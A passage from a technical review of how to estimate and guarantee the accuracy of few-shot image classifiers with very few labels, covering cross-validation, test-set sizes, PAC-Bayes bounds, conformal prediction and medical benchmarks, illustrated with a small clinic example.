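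The bootstrap has a milder form of the same problem. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, found a correlation of about −0.7 between the class proportions of the bootstrap's training and test sets. A random forest averages many decision trees and can test each tree on the examples its bootstrap sample missed. *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error* found that this error estimate was about five points too high in small, balanced gene datasets, and that drawing the same share of each class in every sample largely corrected it. For the clinic, losing training data is probably the bigger problem, because the bootstrap leaves only about three different photographs per condition to train on.

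### Older evidence from brain scans and genes

Researchers in other fields met these problems long before few-shot learning became popular. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) compiled 642 studies that used machine learning to predict diagnoses or mental states from brain scans. Their median sample size was 89. From experiments and simulations with two classes, he estimated that cross-validation can easily be wrong by 15 points with 30 samples and by 10 points with 100. With 100 samples, chance in the test answers alone would account for an error of about 7 points, by the same formula as the yardstick above. He treats that figure as the best case because real samples resemble one another and the fitted model also varies.

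Varoquaux warns against judging the uncertainty of an estimate from the spread between folds. Suppose the clinic's five folds score 80%, 60%, 80%, 40% and 60%. These scores are not independent, because any two of the five models share 15 of their 20 training photographs. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of about 7.5 points. In his simulations, error bars calculated this way were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

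He also found that studies with small samples typically reported higher accuracy than those with large ones. One reason may be that large studies include more varied patients. Another may be that accuracy estimates from small samples are imprecise, so some are very high by luck, and journals are more likely to publish those.

Research on gene expression, the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, led to even more pessimistic conclusions. *Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification* (Dougherty and Dalton, 2013) describes an experiment with tumour samples from 295 breast cancer patients. The researchers drew 50 patients, fitted a classifier to separate good from poor prognoses, estimated its error by leave-one-out cross-validation, and measured its true error on the other 245 patients. They repeated this 10,000 times. The estimates varied widely and had almost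 no relation to the true errors.

The reason lies in how the two vary together. If the estimate has standard deviation s₁, the true value has standard deviation s₂, and their correlation is ρ, then the variance of the gap between them is

s₁² + s₂² − 2ρ · s₁ · s₂

When a classifier's true and estimated errors are highly correlated, the gap between them stays small even if both vary a lot. Hanczar, Hua and Dougherty (2007), in *Decorrelation of the True and Estimated Classifier Errors in High-Dimensional Settings*, found that this correlation often falls sharply when researchers must choose among a huge number of genes, and that the fall reduces the accuracy of the error estimate more than the estimate's variance does.

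For ProtoNet with 5-fold cross-validation, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.5 on miniImageNet and almost 0.9 on Meta-Album, again assuming 600 episodes and normal errors. These correlations are much higher than in the breast cancer experiment, but they are not directly comparable, because Shimabucoro and colleagues drew a new task for each episode, whereas the breast cancer researchers kept one task and drew new training patients. Cross-validation seems able to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, at least roughly. The breast cancer results suggest that it is much worse at showing whether a particular draw of examples was lucky or unlucky, which is the risk that remains once the clinic knows its task.

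Resampling procedures can also err in opposite directions. In *Estimating misclassification error*, Ounpraseuth, Lensing and colleagues (2012) tested a newer procedure that applies cross-validation to bootstrap samples. It made classifiers look considerably better than they were, probably because copies of one example can end up in both the training and the test set. Ordinary cross-validation made classifiers look slightly worse than they were.

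*On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) found that, on medical images, cross-validation predicted later test performance more closely than hold-out did in all 24 comparisons. Its advantage was greatest with the smallest samples. The paper recommends using every available image in cross-validation and then retraining the chosen model on all of them.

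### Using more than right and wrong

The 25-label yardstick is based only on whether each photograph is classified correctly. The embeddings also show how widely a model separates two conditions, and a model that separates them widely is more likely to classify the next photograph correctly. Bendou, Gripon and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model for Predicting Generalization in Few-Shot Classification*, use this separation to predict accuracy without setting any images aside.

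They treat the embeddings of each class as a cloud of points with a normal distribution. For two round clouds of equal spread σ whose centres are a distance r apart, a nearest-prototype classifier with the correct centres has an error rate of

1 − Φ(r / 2σ)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With more than two classes, they draw a large number of artificial points from the fitted clouds and count the classifier's errors on them.

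Estimating r is difficult because each prototype is an average of only k examples and misses the true centre by a random amount, which makes the centres look further apart than they are. In d dimensions, this error increases the squared distance by 2dσ²/k on average. Bendou and colleagues use 512-dimensional embeddings, so with five examples per class the excess is about 205σ². Two classes with identical centres would appear to be about 14σ apart, and the formula would predict almost perfect accuracy when the true accuracy is no better than chance. Bendou and colleagues therefore subtract the excess before predicting accuracy.

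They tested the method on 1,000 five-class problems from each of several image collections. They compared it with a balanced form of leave-one-out, which removes one image of every class at a time and so avoids the problem described earlier. The new method was more accurate with up to about ten examples per class. On one collection, its predictions from 10 examples per class were as good as those of cross-validation from 17. The new method did poorly without the correction to r.

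If the clinic has a nearest-prototype classifier, it could use this method with very little extra work. But the estimates vary a great deal when the classes overlap, which is when the clinic most needs a warning. The method also depends on the clouds having roughly the assumed shape. If the measles photographs fall into two groups, for example because they came from two cameras, the prediction could be badly wrong.

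### Choosing a model for each task

The clinic may only want to know which of several models is best. An estimate that is 10 points too low for every model still ranks them correctly, so a biased procedure might work well for choosing among them.

Shimabucoro and colleagues ranked the five methods in every episode by estimated accuracy and compared the order with the oracle's. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The highest average was about 0.4, for the bootstrap on Meta-Album. They then let each procedure choose a method for each episode and measured the oracle accuracy of its choices. The top row of the table is calculated from their published scores, and the rest are their own results:

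| Way of choosing | CIFAR-FS | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| At random among the five | 71.15% | 62.58% |
| Always the method with the best average | 72.06% (R2D2) | 66.12% (ProtoNet) |
| Hold-out | 71.65% | 62.79% |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 72.38% | 63.73% |
| Leave-one-out | 73.29% | 64.34% |
| Bootstrap | 73.44% | 64.05% |
| Oracle | 80.11% | 71.40% |

On miniImageNet, every procedure did worse than always using ProtoNet, and hold-out was hardly better than a random choice. On CIFAR-FS, choosing a method for each task improved accuracy by up to 1.4 points over R2D2. The five methods' averages are much closer together on CIFAR-FS, so a wrong choice loses less accuracy there. The comparison on Meta-Album is unreliable because the paper gives the same Baseline average there as on miniImageNet, 59.36%, and one of the two is probably a copying error.

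The gap of several points below the oracle may exaggerate how much a better procedure could gain. The researchers do not make clear whether they picked the best method on the same query images that they used to score it. If they did, part of the oracle's lead is luck.

Leave-one-out had good results, but on miniImageNet it estimated the accuracy of both MAML and Baseline++ at around 20%, so it would rarely have chosen either. Leaving out MAML helped, since it is one of the weaker methods there, but Baseline++ has the second-highest average accuracy.

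Choosing between models is hard because the differences between them are small compared with the noise. Suppose that on eight of the clinic's 25 photographs, one model is right and the other is wrong. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the right one on any of the eight, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √8/25, or 11 percentage points. A true advantage of three points would be too small to detect reliably.

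Choosing a setting within one method can improve accuracy more. Shimabucoro and colleagues used 5-fold cross-validation to set how strongly Baseline penalises large weights. Accuracy rose from 71.17% to 72.89% on CIFAR-FS and from 59.36% to 62.11% on miniImageNet.

Luo and colleagues had less success. They found that accuracy depends heavily on the settings used to adapt a pretrained model, that the best settings change from task to task, and that cross-validation on the few labelled images does not reliably find them. With one image per class, ordinary cross-validation is impossible, because leaving out an image leaves its class with none to train on.

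Results for text are similar. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) found that prompts chosen by cross-validation were only slightly better than prompts chosen at random, and much worse than those chosen with extra labelled examples. *FewNLU* (2021) tested ways of choosing settings for language models with 64 labelled texts. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the settings chosen by leave-one-out gave a test accuracy of 63.91%, compared with 77.80% for ordinary cross-validation and 79.42% for repeated random splits. The leave-one-out scores had a correlation of −0.51 with the test results, so settings with higher scores tended to do worse on the test.

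Many published few-shot results avoid this difficulty by using labels that a real user would not have. According to *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026), the standard way of testing few-shot methods on CLIP assumes labelled data beyond the support set. The paper cites earlier work in which leading methods beat a simple linear classifier only after tuning on a large validation set for each task. *LAMP* examines how much its own method depends on such labels, using four training images per class of EuroSAT satellite photographs and up to 540 per class for tuning. With only one validation image per class, the tuning procedure rejected the method's layer-by-layer corrections in 19 of 20 cases.

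Tuning a model on too few labels can make it less accurate. *The Sample Complexity of Parameter-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) trained the last layer of a CLIP model with many settings and chose among the results using a validation set. With 32 or fewer validation shots, the chosen model was less accurate than the original. A more cautious rule, which accounted for how far training had moved each candidate's weights, improved on the original. With 64 or more shots, the two rules did equally well.

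*Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) retrieves other images of the same classes and uses them for validation, which leaves the whole support set for training. It chooses which version of a model to keep by combining accuracy on the retrieved images with accuracy on the support set. This is attractive for common objects, but a clinic would have more trouble finding reliable photographs of a rare disease, and retrieved images may differ from its own in lighting, camera and patients.

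Choosing the model with the highest score also makes that score unreliable as an estimate of the model's accuracy. Varoquaux used brain scans of a person looking at faces and places, and reversed the labels in every other session so that no method could do better than 50%. He then tried almost 50 standard combinations of classifier and settings. Their cross-validation scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but the best score was 71% with only four. A clinic that keeps the highest-scoring of several models therefore needs to measure its accuracy on photographs that were not used to choose it.

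## Test cases, bounds and prediction sets for one task

Cross-validation on 25 photographs often misestimates accuracy by about 9 points, mainly because 25 right-or-wrong answers provide so little information. A clinic that needs more certainty can label more cases. If that isn't possible, it can use evidence from other tasks and models, or a method with a mathematical guarantee.

### Fresh test cases

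The most dependable check is to test the final model on cases that were not used to train or select it. If the model gets k of n such cases right, an exact 95% binomial interval gives the range of true accuracies that fit the result. The lower limit is the accuracy at which k or more right answers would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the accuracy at which k or fewer would. The interval is 59% to 93% for 20 right answers out of 25, 71% to 87% for 80 out of 100, and 76% to 84% for 320 out of 400.

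For a detector, the clinic usually cares most about sensitivity, the share of true cases that the detector flags, and only true cases can measure it. Suppose the detector catches all n true cases in a test. A detector with a sensitivity of exactly 90% would do this with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 29. Catching 29 out of 29 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that sensitivity exceeds 90%. To show that it exceeds 95%, the detector must catch 59 out of 59. If the clinic allows some misses, it needs more cases:

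| Misses allowed | True cases needed to show sensitivity above 90% | True cases needed to show sensitivity above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

Good detectors often fail the shortest test. A detector with a true sensitivity of 95% has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 cases. Its chance of passing rises to 41% with 61 cases and two allowed misses. The clinic has to choose the row before it starts, because continuing to 46 cases after one miss in the first 29 gives the detector a second chance to pass.

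These numbers apply to each condition separately. If the clinic tests its model on five new photographs of each of its five conditions and the model classifies all 25 correctly, the five measles photographs show only that its sensitivity for measles exceeds 55%. Ten photographs of one patient's rash do not count as ten cases, because a model that misreads one will probably misread the others.

The calculation applies to any model, learning method or earlier training, but it assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will be used on. Such a sample is hard to get for a rare disease. If one patient in 100 has the disease, the clinic would have to test about 5,900 patients to find 59 true cases.

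### Rare cases and false alarms

Benchmark episodes usually contain the same number of query images from each class. Clinics and security teams mostly see patients without the disease or events that aren't attacks, so a given detector's alarms are less likely to be right there. In an episode with equal classes, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity (the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged) is right in 90% of its alarms.

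Now suppose that one person in 100 has the disease. Among 1,000 people, the detector flags 9 of the 10 who have it and 99 of the 990 who do not. Only 9 of its 108 alarms, about 8%, are right. In general, if a share π of cases are true cases, the share of alarms that are right is

sensitivity · π / [sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π)]

Accuracy does not reveal the problem. The detector classifies 90% of the 1,000 people correctly, but a program that never raises an alarm would classify 99% correctly.

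At the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. Even to show that specificity exceeds 99%, the clinic needs to test 299 non-cases without a single false alarm, though non-cases are easy to find when the disease is rare.

### Results on other tasks as prior knowledge

A clinic that cannot collect enough test cases may know how the same method did elsewhere. Suppose the method's accuracy on similar tasks averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 9 points between tasks. On the clinic's own task, 25 labelled cases give an estimate of 50%, with a standard error of 10 points. If both kinds of variation follow a normal curve, the best combination weights each figure by the inverse of its variance:

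(70/9² + 50/10²) / (1/9² + 1/10²) ≈ 61

The standard error of the combined estimate is 1/√(1/9² + 1/10²), or about 6.7 points. This is a third less than the standard error of the clinic's own result, so across many similar tasks the combined estimates will be closer to the truth. The other tasks affect the estimate less as labels accumulate. If 100 cases also gave 50%, the combined estimate would be about 55%.

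The average across tasks can pull up the accuracy estimate for a failing task. Suppose the model's true accuracy on this task is 50%, and the clinic will use the model if the estimate exceeds 60%. The clinic would wrongly accept the model about 16% of the time using only its own 25 labels, and about 59% of the time using the combined estimate. Combining the data reduces the average error over all tasks but allows larger errors on unusual ones, and the clinic may be trying to detect an unusual task. It would be safer to use the other tasks to decide how many cases to label, and to base the final decision on the clinic's own results.

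The 9 points should also include only the spread of true accuracies, not the chance variation that small query sets add. The other tasks also have to resemble the clinic's. Woerner and colleagues' TAIL was almost perfect on miniImageNet but hardly better than guessing on chest X-rays, so a prior based on miniImageNet would be badly wrong for chest X-rays. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) argues that AI researchers still underestimate how hard it is to repeat a test result on new data. It cites a study by Piérard and colleagues, who could not even reliably predict how computer-vision methods would rank in a new domain.

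### Estimators that learn from other models

Several systems from 2026 use past results in more elaborate ways. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, present MetaEvaluator, which estimates a model's accuracy on a dataset that has no labels at all. It starts from the observation that models tend to lose accuracy as new data move away from their training data. The system works in four steps:

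1. For many reference models and many labelled datasets, it measures how far the model's embeddings of the dataset lie from those of the model's training data, using three measures of distance.
2. It trains a small network to predict accuracy from these distances. Each reference model also gets its own short list of adjustable numbers, which describes how that model responds to change.
3. For a new model, it adjusts only this list, using labelled datasets on which the model's accuracy is known.
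4. It measures the distances for the unlabelled dataset and predicts the model's accuracy there.

On image classification, the predicted accuracy was off by an average of 3.76 points, compared with about 10 to 17 points for the rival methods. Testing a model with 70% accuracy on about 95 labelled images would give a similar average error. For large language models that return only text, the error was 4.71 points on turning questions into database queries.

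These figures are averages over many pairs of datasets, so they do not show how wrong the prediction could be for a single pair. Each dataset used to train the estimator had 10,000 examples, far more than a small clinic has, even counting unlabeled ones. The distances also depend on the images and the model but not on the correct labels, and no amount of training can change that. If doctors discovered that they had been confusing two conditions and swapped the labels, the model's true accuracy would change but the estimate would stay the same.

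*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind, reduces the number of labels or human ratings needed to estimate a new model's average score. AI models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so ProEval uses other models' results to estimate how difficult each question is and how strongly the scores on any two questions are correlated. It then picks the questions whose answers would most reduce the uncertainty about the new model's average. To get within one percentage point, it needed 8 to 65 times fewer questions than competing methods, and often no more than 27.

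This depends on the new model behaving like the old ones. Huang and colleagues warn that an unusual model can make the estimate worse (negative transfer). ProEval therefore groups models by their past results, learns only from the new model's group, and gives no estimate if that group has fewer than three models. Few-shot users could sensibly copy this rule when they borrow from other tasks. However, the most direct version of ProEval would save the clinic little labelling, because it requires graded results from other models on the same cases. Another version relies on similarity between questions instead, which again assumes that similar-looking cases are equally difficult.

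*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) also predicts benchmark scores from other results, using a method called BenchPress. The method estimates how reliable each prediction is, partly from how much several predictors disagree. For someone with one task, a warning that a particular prediction may be wrong is more useful than a low average error, unless the predictors all make the same mistake.

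The usual way of judging such estimators has drawn criticism. Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, examine active testing, which chooses the most informative test cases for an expert to label. Researchers mostly score these methods by the root mean squared error (RMSE) over many repetitions. Its square is the sum of two parts:

RMSE² = bias² + variance

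Bias is a consistent tendency to estimate too high or too low, while variance measures how much the estimates scatter. RMSE combines the two, so it can stay steady when bias grows and variance falls. Zhu and colleagues estimated the accuracy of a text classifier that was right 69.5% of the time. The RMSE of active testing stayed between 3.4 and 3.6 points with 10 to 100 labels, but its average estimate was consistently too high with 60 to 100 labels.

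A standard significance test has the opposite weakness. With 20 labels, active testing had negligible bias, but the test still rejected it because the estimates varied so little that even a tiny bias was detectable. Zhu and colleagues propose choosing a tolerance, such as two points, and testing whether the average estimate is within that distance of the truth.

The proposal makes the size of an acceptable error explicit, but it still tests the average over many repetitions. An estimator that is 10 points too high half the time and 10 points too low the other half has no bias, so it would pass with enough repetitions. A clinic runs the procedure once, so it needs to know how likely a single estimate is to fall outside the tolerance.

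### PAC-Bayes bounds

Learning theory can bound a model's true error from the training examples alone. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* applies one family of these bounds, called PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), to large networks trained on about 100 examples.

The bound applies to a random choice of model rather than a single one. Before seeing the data, the user fixes a probability distribution P over possible models, called the prior. Training then produces a new distribution Q, and each prediction comes from a model drawn afresh from Q. Let L̂(Q) be the average error on the n training examples and L(Q) the average error on future cases. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples,

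L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

The term KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved Q from P. A learner that moves a long way can fit the quirks of its examples, so the bound makes a larger allowance for it. With a divergence of 2 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the allowance is

| Labelled examples | Guaranteed gap between training error and true error |
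|---|---|
| 25 | 41 points |
| 100 | 22 points |
| 1,000 | 8 points |

With 25 examples, a model that makes no errors in training has a guaranteed accuracy of only 59%. Even if the divergence were zero, meaning the model had learned nothing from the examples, the gap between training accuracy and guaranteed accuracy would be 36 points.

For most neural networks, the divergence is so large that the bound allows an error of 100% or more. If P and Q are normal distributions with the same variance v for every weight, and d is the distance between their centres, the divergence is d²/(2v). The researchers set v to 0.05, and their image network has about 88 million weights. If training moved each weight by 0.001, the divergence would be about 880, and with 100 examples the bound on the gap would exceed 200 percentage points.

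Model merging avoids this by leaving the network's own weights alone. Suppose that k versions of a network already exist, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, with weights θ₁ to θₖ. The merged network is

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₖθₖ

and training adjusts only the mixing weights α. With seven versions there are seven numbers to learn, however large the network is. If each moves by 0.1, the divergence is 0.7.

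The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on eight datasets. They then treated each dataset in turn as a new task, merging the seven other versions with the help of 100 labelled images. In one method, each version has a single mixing weight. In another, each of the network's 28 layers has its own, which makes 196 weights in all. These are the measured errors and the guaranteed upper limits, in percent, calculated with a slightly tighter formula than the one above:

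| Dataset | 7 weights: measured | 7 weights: limit | 196 weights: measured | 196 weights: limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite photographs) | 34.1 | 61.3 | 29.2 | none |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 64.5 | 77.6 | 53.5 | none |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 34.0 | 54.1 | 28.8 | none |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 14.9 | 34.5 | 11.3 | none |
| DTD (textures) | 56.8 | 63.8 | 56.5 | none |

The method with 196 weights was more accurate on every dataset, but its bounds were all vacuous. Training it to minimise the bound instead of the error on the examples produced usable bounds but made it much less accurate. On EuroSAT, for instance, the measured error rose from 29.2% to 47.1%.

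A compromise is to use 50 of the images to choose the prior and the other 50 to train further and calculate the bound. The prior is then close to a good model, so the divergence stays small. On EuroSAT, this reduced the bound to 48.3%, with a measured error of 33.3%. It also gave a better bound than the seven-weight method on MNIST, but worse bounds on the other three datasets.

Earlier methods could not give these guarantees for very large networks with so few examples, but the guarantees are still too weak for most clinics. A limit of 48.3% on the error guarantees an accuracy of at least 51.7%. If the clinic instead kept 50 images for testing and its model classified 33 of them correctly, it could claim with 95% confidence that accuracy exceeds about 53%. However, the model would have learned from only half the images, and the researchers found that their approach usually gave a better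 guarantee than this kind of split. With a few thousand images, they could guarantee a true error within 5 percentage points of the training error on all five datasets.

The table also leaves out the other three image datasets, where merging hardly improved on CLIP with no training on the task. Results were similarly mixed for the language model Mistral-7B, with merging improving it on 15 of 27 reasoning tasks. The bound was usable on all 15 but empty on 10 of the other 12. A user therefore needs a collection of existing models that includes some relevant to the task.

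Drawing a new model for each prediction could give the same photograph different diagnoses on different occasions. The researchers also tested a version that picks one fixed model from a list of M candidates drawn up in advance. The divergence is then at most ln M. With 100 candidates and 100 examples, the formula above gives a guaranteed gap of about 25 points, so using a fixed model weakens the guarantee only slightly.

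Unlike an estimate based on other tasks, a PAC-Bayes bound holds for the task being tested even if that task is unusual. But it assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. A new camera, another hospital or an attacker who changes tactics can break this assumption, and the formula would not reveal it. The bound also limits the overall error, not the error for each condition. If the clinic's five conditions are equally common, a model with an overall error of 20% might miss every case of measles.

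### Prediction sets

When a model cannot be accurate enough, it may still be useful if it indicates which of its answers are doubtful. Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer, but these probabilities can be misleading. *BayesAdapter* (Morales-Álvarez, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2024) compared eight ways of adapting CLIP on 11 datasets. On one version of CLIP, the method with the second-highest accuracy, 69.8%, gave probabilities that differed from its accuracy by an average of 13.8 points. The paper's own method keeps a range of plausible classifiers instead of a single one and averages their predictions. It was about as accurate, at 69.5%, with an average gap of 4.2 points, but it offers no guarantee for a new task.

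Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set includes the right one, a rate known as coverage. Suppose the clinic has fitted a nearest-prototype classifier and has 25 further labelled photographs that it did not use for training. To get a coverage of at least 90%, it would proceed as follows:

1. Measure the distance from each of the 25 photographs to the prototype of its correct condition.
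2. Sort the distances and take the 24th smallest as the cutoff, because 90% of 25 + 1 is 23.4, which rounds up to 24.
3. For a new patient, list every condition whose prototype lies within the cutoff.

If the new patient is like the others, the distance to the correct prototype is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the ranking, so it falls within the cutoff with probability 24/26, or about 92%. This holds even for a bad classifier, but its lists will be longer. A list of all five conditions is useless to a doctor, who could act on a shorter one such as "measles or chickenpox".

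With few labels, a high coverage guarantee makes the lists useless. Suppose the clinic wants the guarantee to hold for each condition separately and has five unused photographs of each. The highest coverage it can guarantee with a finite cutoff is 5/6, or 83%. Anything higher requires an infinite cutoff, which puts all five conditions on every list.

*Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) uses other tasks to shorten the lists. A network trained on some of those tasks predicts the cutoff for a new task from its few examples. The researchers then check the network's predictions on further tasks with plenty of labels, and add a fixed correction that brings average coverage up to the target. They tested the method on miniImageNet with 10 classes and 16 examples of each. At a target of 95%, ordinary conformal prediction listed all 10 classes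 every time, whereas their method listed 3.8 on average. At 90%, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 4.2 classes and their method 2.9.

### Average coverage and the coverage on one task

Fisch and colleagues state that their guarantee holds on average across tasks. An average coverage of 90% is compatible with 93.3% on nine tasks out of ten and 60% on the tenth. A clinic with the tenth task would find that its lists omit the right diagnosis for 40% of its patients, even though the guarantee still holds. Average accuracy can hide a failing task in the same way, but the failure may be more dangerous here because the clinic has been promised 90%. Coverage on each task approaches the target as the number of examples from that task increases, but Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary conformal prediction also works well by then.

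Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning*, object to this average, pointing out that hospitals need correct results for every group of patients. Their method finds a suitable cutoff for each of many labelled tasks, then chooses one generous enough for nearly all of them. The user sets the three numbers in the guarantee, for example that, with 95% confidence in the calibration, at least 90% of new tasks will have at least 90% coverage. A "new task" here includes the draw of its support set.

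This limits how many tasks can fall short, but a clinic still cannot tell whether its own is among them. The method also needs a lot of data from other tasks. With the settings in this example, the lists will be trivial unless there are at least 59 other tasks, each with at least 29 labelled cases for calibration. These are the same numbers as in the sensitivity tests.

A guarantee for each task is possible with fewer labels. *Few-Shot Calibration of Set Predictors via Meta-Learned Cross-Validation-Based Conformal Prediction* (Park, Cohen and Simeone, 2022) presents meta-XB, which uses cross-validation so that every example can serve for both training and calibration. It uses other tasks only to choose settings that produce small prediction sets. If those tasks are misleading, the sets become larger but coverage stays at the target.

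With a small support set, the number of folds limits the coverage a user can request. By the paper's formula, a clinic with 25 photographs could request at most about 83% coverage with five folds, but up to 96% with leave-one-out. The class imbalance that spoils leave-one-out estimates of accuracy would not break the coverage guarantee, although it could lengthen the lists.

Even a guarantee for each task holds only on average over possible support sets, and the clinic has only one. In the earlier example with 25 unused photographs, coverage averages 92%. But if the distances vary continuously, about 27% of possible sets of 25 photographs would give coverage below 90%, and 5% would give coverage below about 82%. A clinic that wants protection against an unlucky set has to set a higher coverage target or label more cases.

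*Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025) tested conformal prediction on nine medical tasks, including grading prostate cancer and detecting disease in chest X-rays. Adapting the models with 16 labelled images per class raised accuracy by an average of 16.9 points. But when the researchers used the same images to set the cutoff, coverage fell below the target, because a model fits its training images better than new ones.

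The solution is to treat each new image as part of the training data. For every possible label, the method adds the image to the support set with that label, refits the classifier, and checks whether the image looks out of place among the others. It keeps the labels for which the image does not look out of place. If the image is like the others, the correct label passes at the target rate. The method requires one fit per label for each image, so the paper introduces a classifier that needs no iterative training. On a skin dataset with 16 classes, this took about 30 milliseconds per image instead of 2.8 seconds. The lists of kept labels were up to 27% shorter than those from the unadapted models, and average coverage stayed at the target.

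On individual datasets, however, coverage usually missed the target to some extent, even for the standard method without adaptation. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues attribute this to test images that come from different patients, a support set that has equal numbers of each class when the test set does not, and chance error from small samples. The guarantee requires new cases to be interchangeable with the labelled ones, which they accept may be unrealistic in medicine. A clinic that relies on prediction sets should therefore check their coverage on fresh cases, which takes about as many labels as testing accuracy.

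The table below compares the methods. "Like the sample" means that future cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

| Method | Labels needed on the user's task | What is guaranteed | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh test cases | 29 true cases, all caught, to show sensitivity above 90%; 59 for 95% | A lower limit on sensitivity, with 95% confidence | The user of this fitted model, if cases are like the sample |
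| Cross-validation | None beyond the support set | Nothing | No one |
| Prior from other tasks | Any number; 25 in the example | A smaller average error, if the tasks are similar | Someone with many tasks |
| MetaEvaluator | None, but many unlabelled cases and labelled datasets from elsewhere | Nothing for a single dataset | Someone comparing many models |
| ProEval | Often 27 or fewer, plus results from other models | An unbiased estimate, if the new model resembles the others | Developers who test similar models repeatedly |
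| PAC-Bayes bound with merged models | About 100, all usable for training | An upper limit on overall error, for 95% of support draws | The user of this task, if cases are like the sample |
| Conformal prediction with unused cases | At least 9 for 90% coverage or 19 for 95% | Coverage on this task, averaged over calibration sets | The user of this task, if cases are like the sample |
| Conformal prediction with a learned cutoff | A few per class; 16 in the tests | Coverage averaged over tasks | Someone with many tasks |
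| PAC prediction sets | A few, plus at least 59 other tasks in the example | Coverage on a stated share of tasks | Someone with many tasks, or a user who accepts the remaining risk |
| meta-XB | None beyond the support set | Coverage on each task, averaged over support draws | The user of this task, if cases are like the sample |
| Full conformal adaptation | None beyond the support set; 16 per class in the main tests | Coverage on each task, averaged over support draws | The user of this task, if cases are like the sample |

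## Evaluating a few-shot model for a diagnosis

Hospitals turn to few-shot learning when labelled images are hard to get. Pachetti and Colantonio (2023), who reviewed 80 articles on few-shot learning in medical imaging, say these images are scarce mainly because privacy concerns limit the data, scans are expensive, and specialists must label each one. A rare disease may never have enough patients to train a model in the usual way, and a new disease does not have enough yet.

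### How medical studies score themselves

Of the 27 image classification articles in the review, 14 did not specifically test robustness. Most of the others ran ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see which ones help. Only two repeated their experiments several times. Pachetti and Colantonio also judged eight of the 27 to be at high risk of bias, always because of how the researchers analysed their results.

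The review lists the best result from each article, and many of these are means over several diseases. For example, one method averages 81.9% accuracy over several skin diseases and 70.3% over several lung diseases.

Newer benchmarks come closer to clinical practice but still average over episodes. *MetaChest* (Montalvo-Lezama and Fuentes-Pineda, 2025) combines 479,215 chest X-rays from four public databases. Its test episodes can mix new findings with ones from the model's earlier training, since most patients in a clinic have familiar problems. It uses the AUC, reported as a percentage, to measure how well the model ranks cases above non-cases.

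With 30 examples per finding, one of their models averaged 83.80 ± 0.31 on new findings and 86.49 ± 0.11 on familiar ones. Over 10,000 episodes, those intervals imply standard deviations of about 16 and 6 points, so scores varied much more on new findings.

None of those new findings is rare. Each one, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart, appears in more than 21,000 of the X-rays. Hernia, the rarest finding in the collection with 1,231 images, appears only in the data used to tune the models.

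AUC also leaves out the threshold that every clinic has to choose, above which the software raises an alarm. *HAAF* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for instance, detects abnormal tissue from a few examples and reports only measures that do not depend on a threshold. A doctor needs to know the sensitivity and the number of false alarms at the chosen threshold.

### Twenty support sets for each disease task

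Kang and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on how much a medical few-shot model depends on its support set. They used 11 image datasets, including brain scans, chest X-rays, skin photographs and tissue slides. The models all build on BiomedCLIP, a vision-language model trained on biomedical images and captions. The experiment had four steps:

1. Put 30% of each dataset's images in a pool for support sets and keep the other 70% as a fixed test set.
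2. Draw 20 support sets from the pool for each of five sizes: 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 images per class. Give every method the same draws.
3. If a method's training involves chance, train it three times on each support set and average the three scores.
4. Report the mean over the 20 draws and the CVaR for the worst 20%, which is the mean of the four lowest scores.

Averaging the three training runs separates the effect of the support images from the effect of randomness in training. Earlier biomedical studies varied both at once.

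On a dataset of 21,165 chest X-rays in four classes, including COVID-19, the prompt-learning method CoOp scored 33.9% with its worst support set and 74.4% with its best on the same test images. The score of a newer method, BiomedCoOp, varied by 17.3 points across the same support sets.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of the 13 methods, averaged over the 11 datasets. BiomedCLIP without adaptation scored 54.35%. Tip-Adapter stores the support images and compares new images with them, while LP++ trains a simple classifier that combines images with text. PARA is the method Kang and colleagues propose.

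| Method | 1 per class: mean | 1 per class: worst 20% | 2 per class: mean | 2 per class: worst 20% | 16 per class: mean | 16 per class: worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip-Adapter | 55.12 | 54.27 | 55.99 | 54.86 | 61.91 | 59.71 |
| LP++ | 53.99 | 43.73 | 58.48 | 49.43 | 70.58 | 67.00 |
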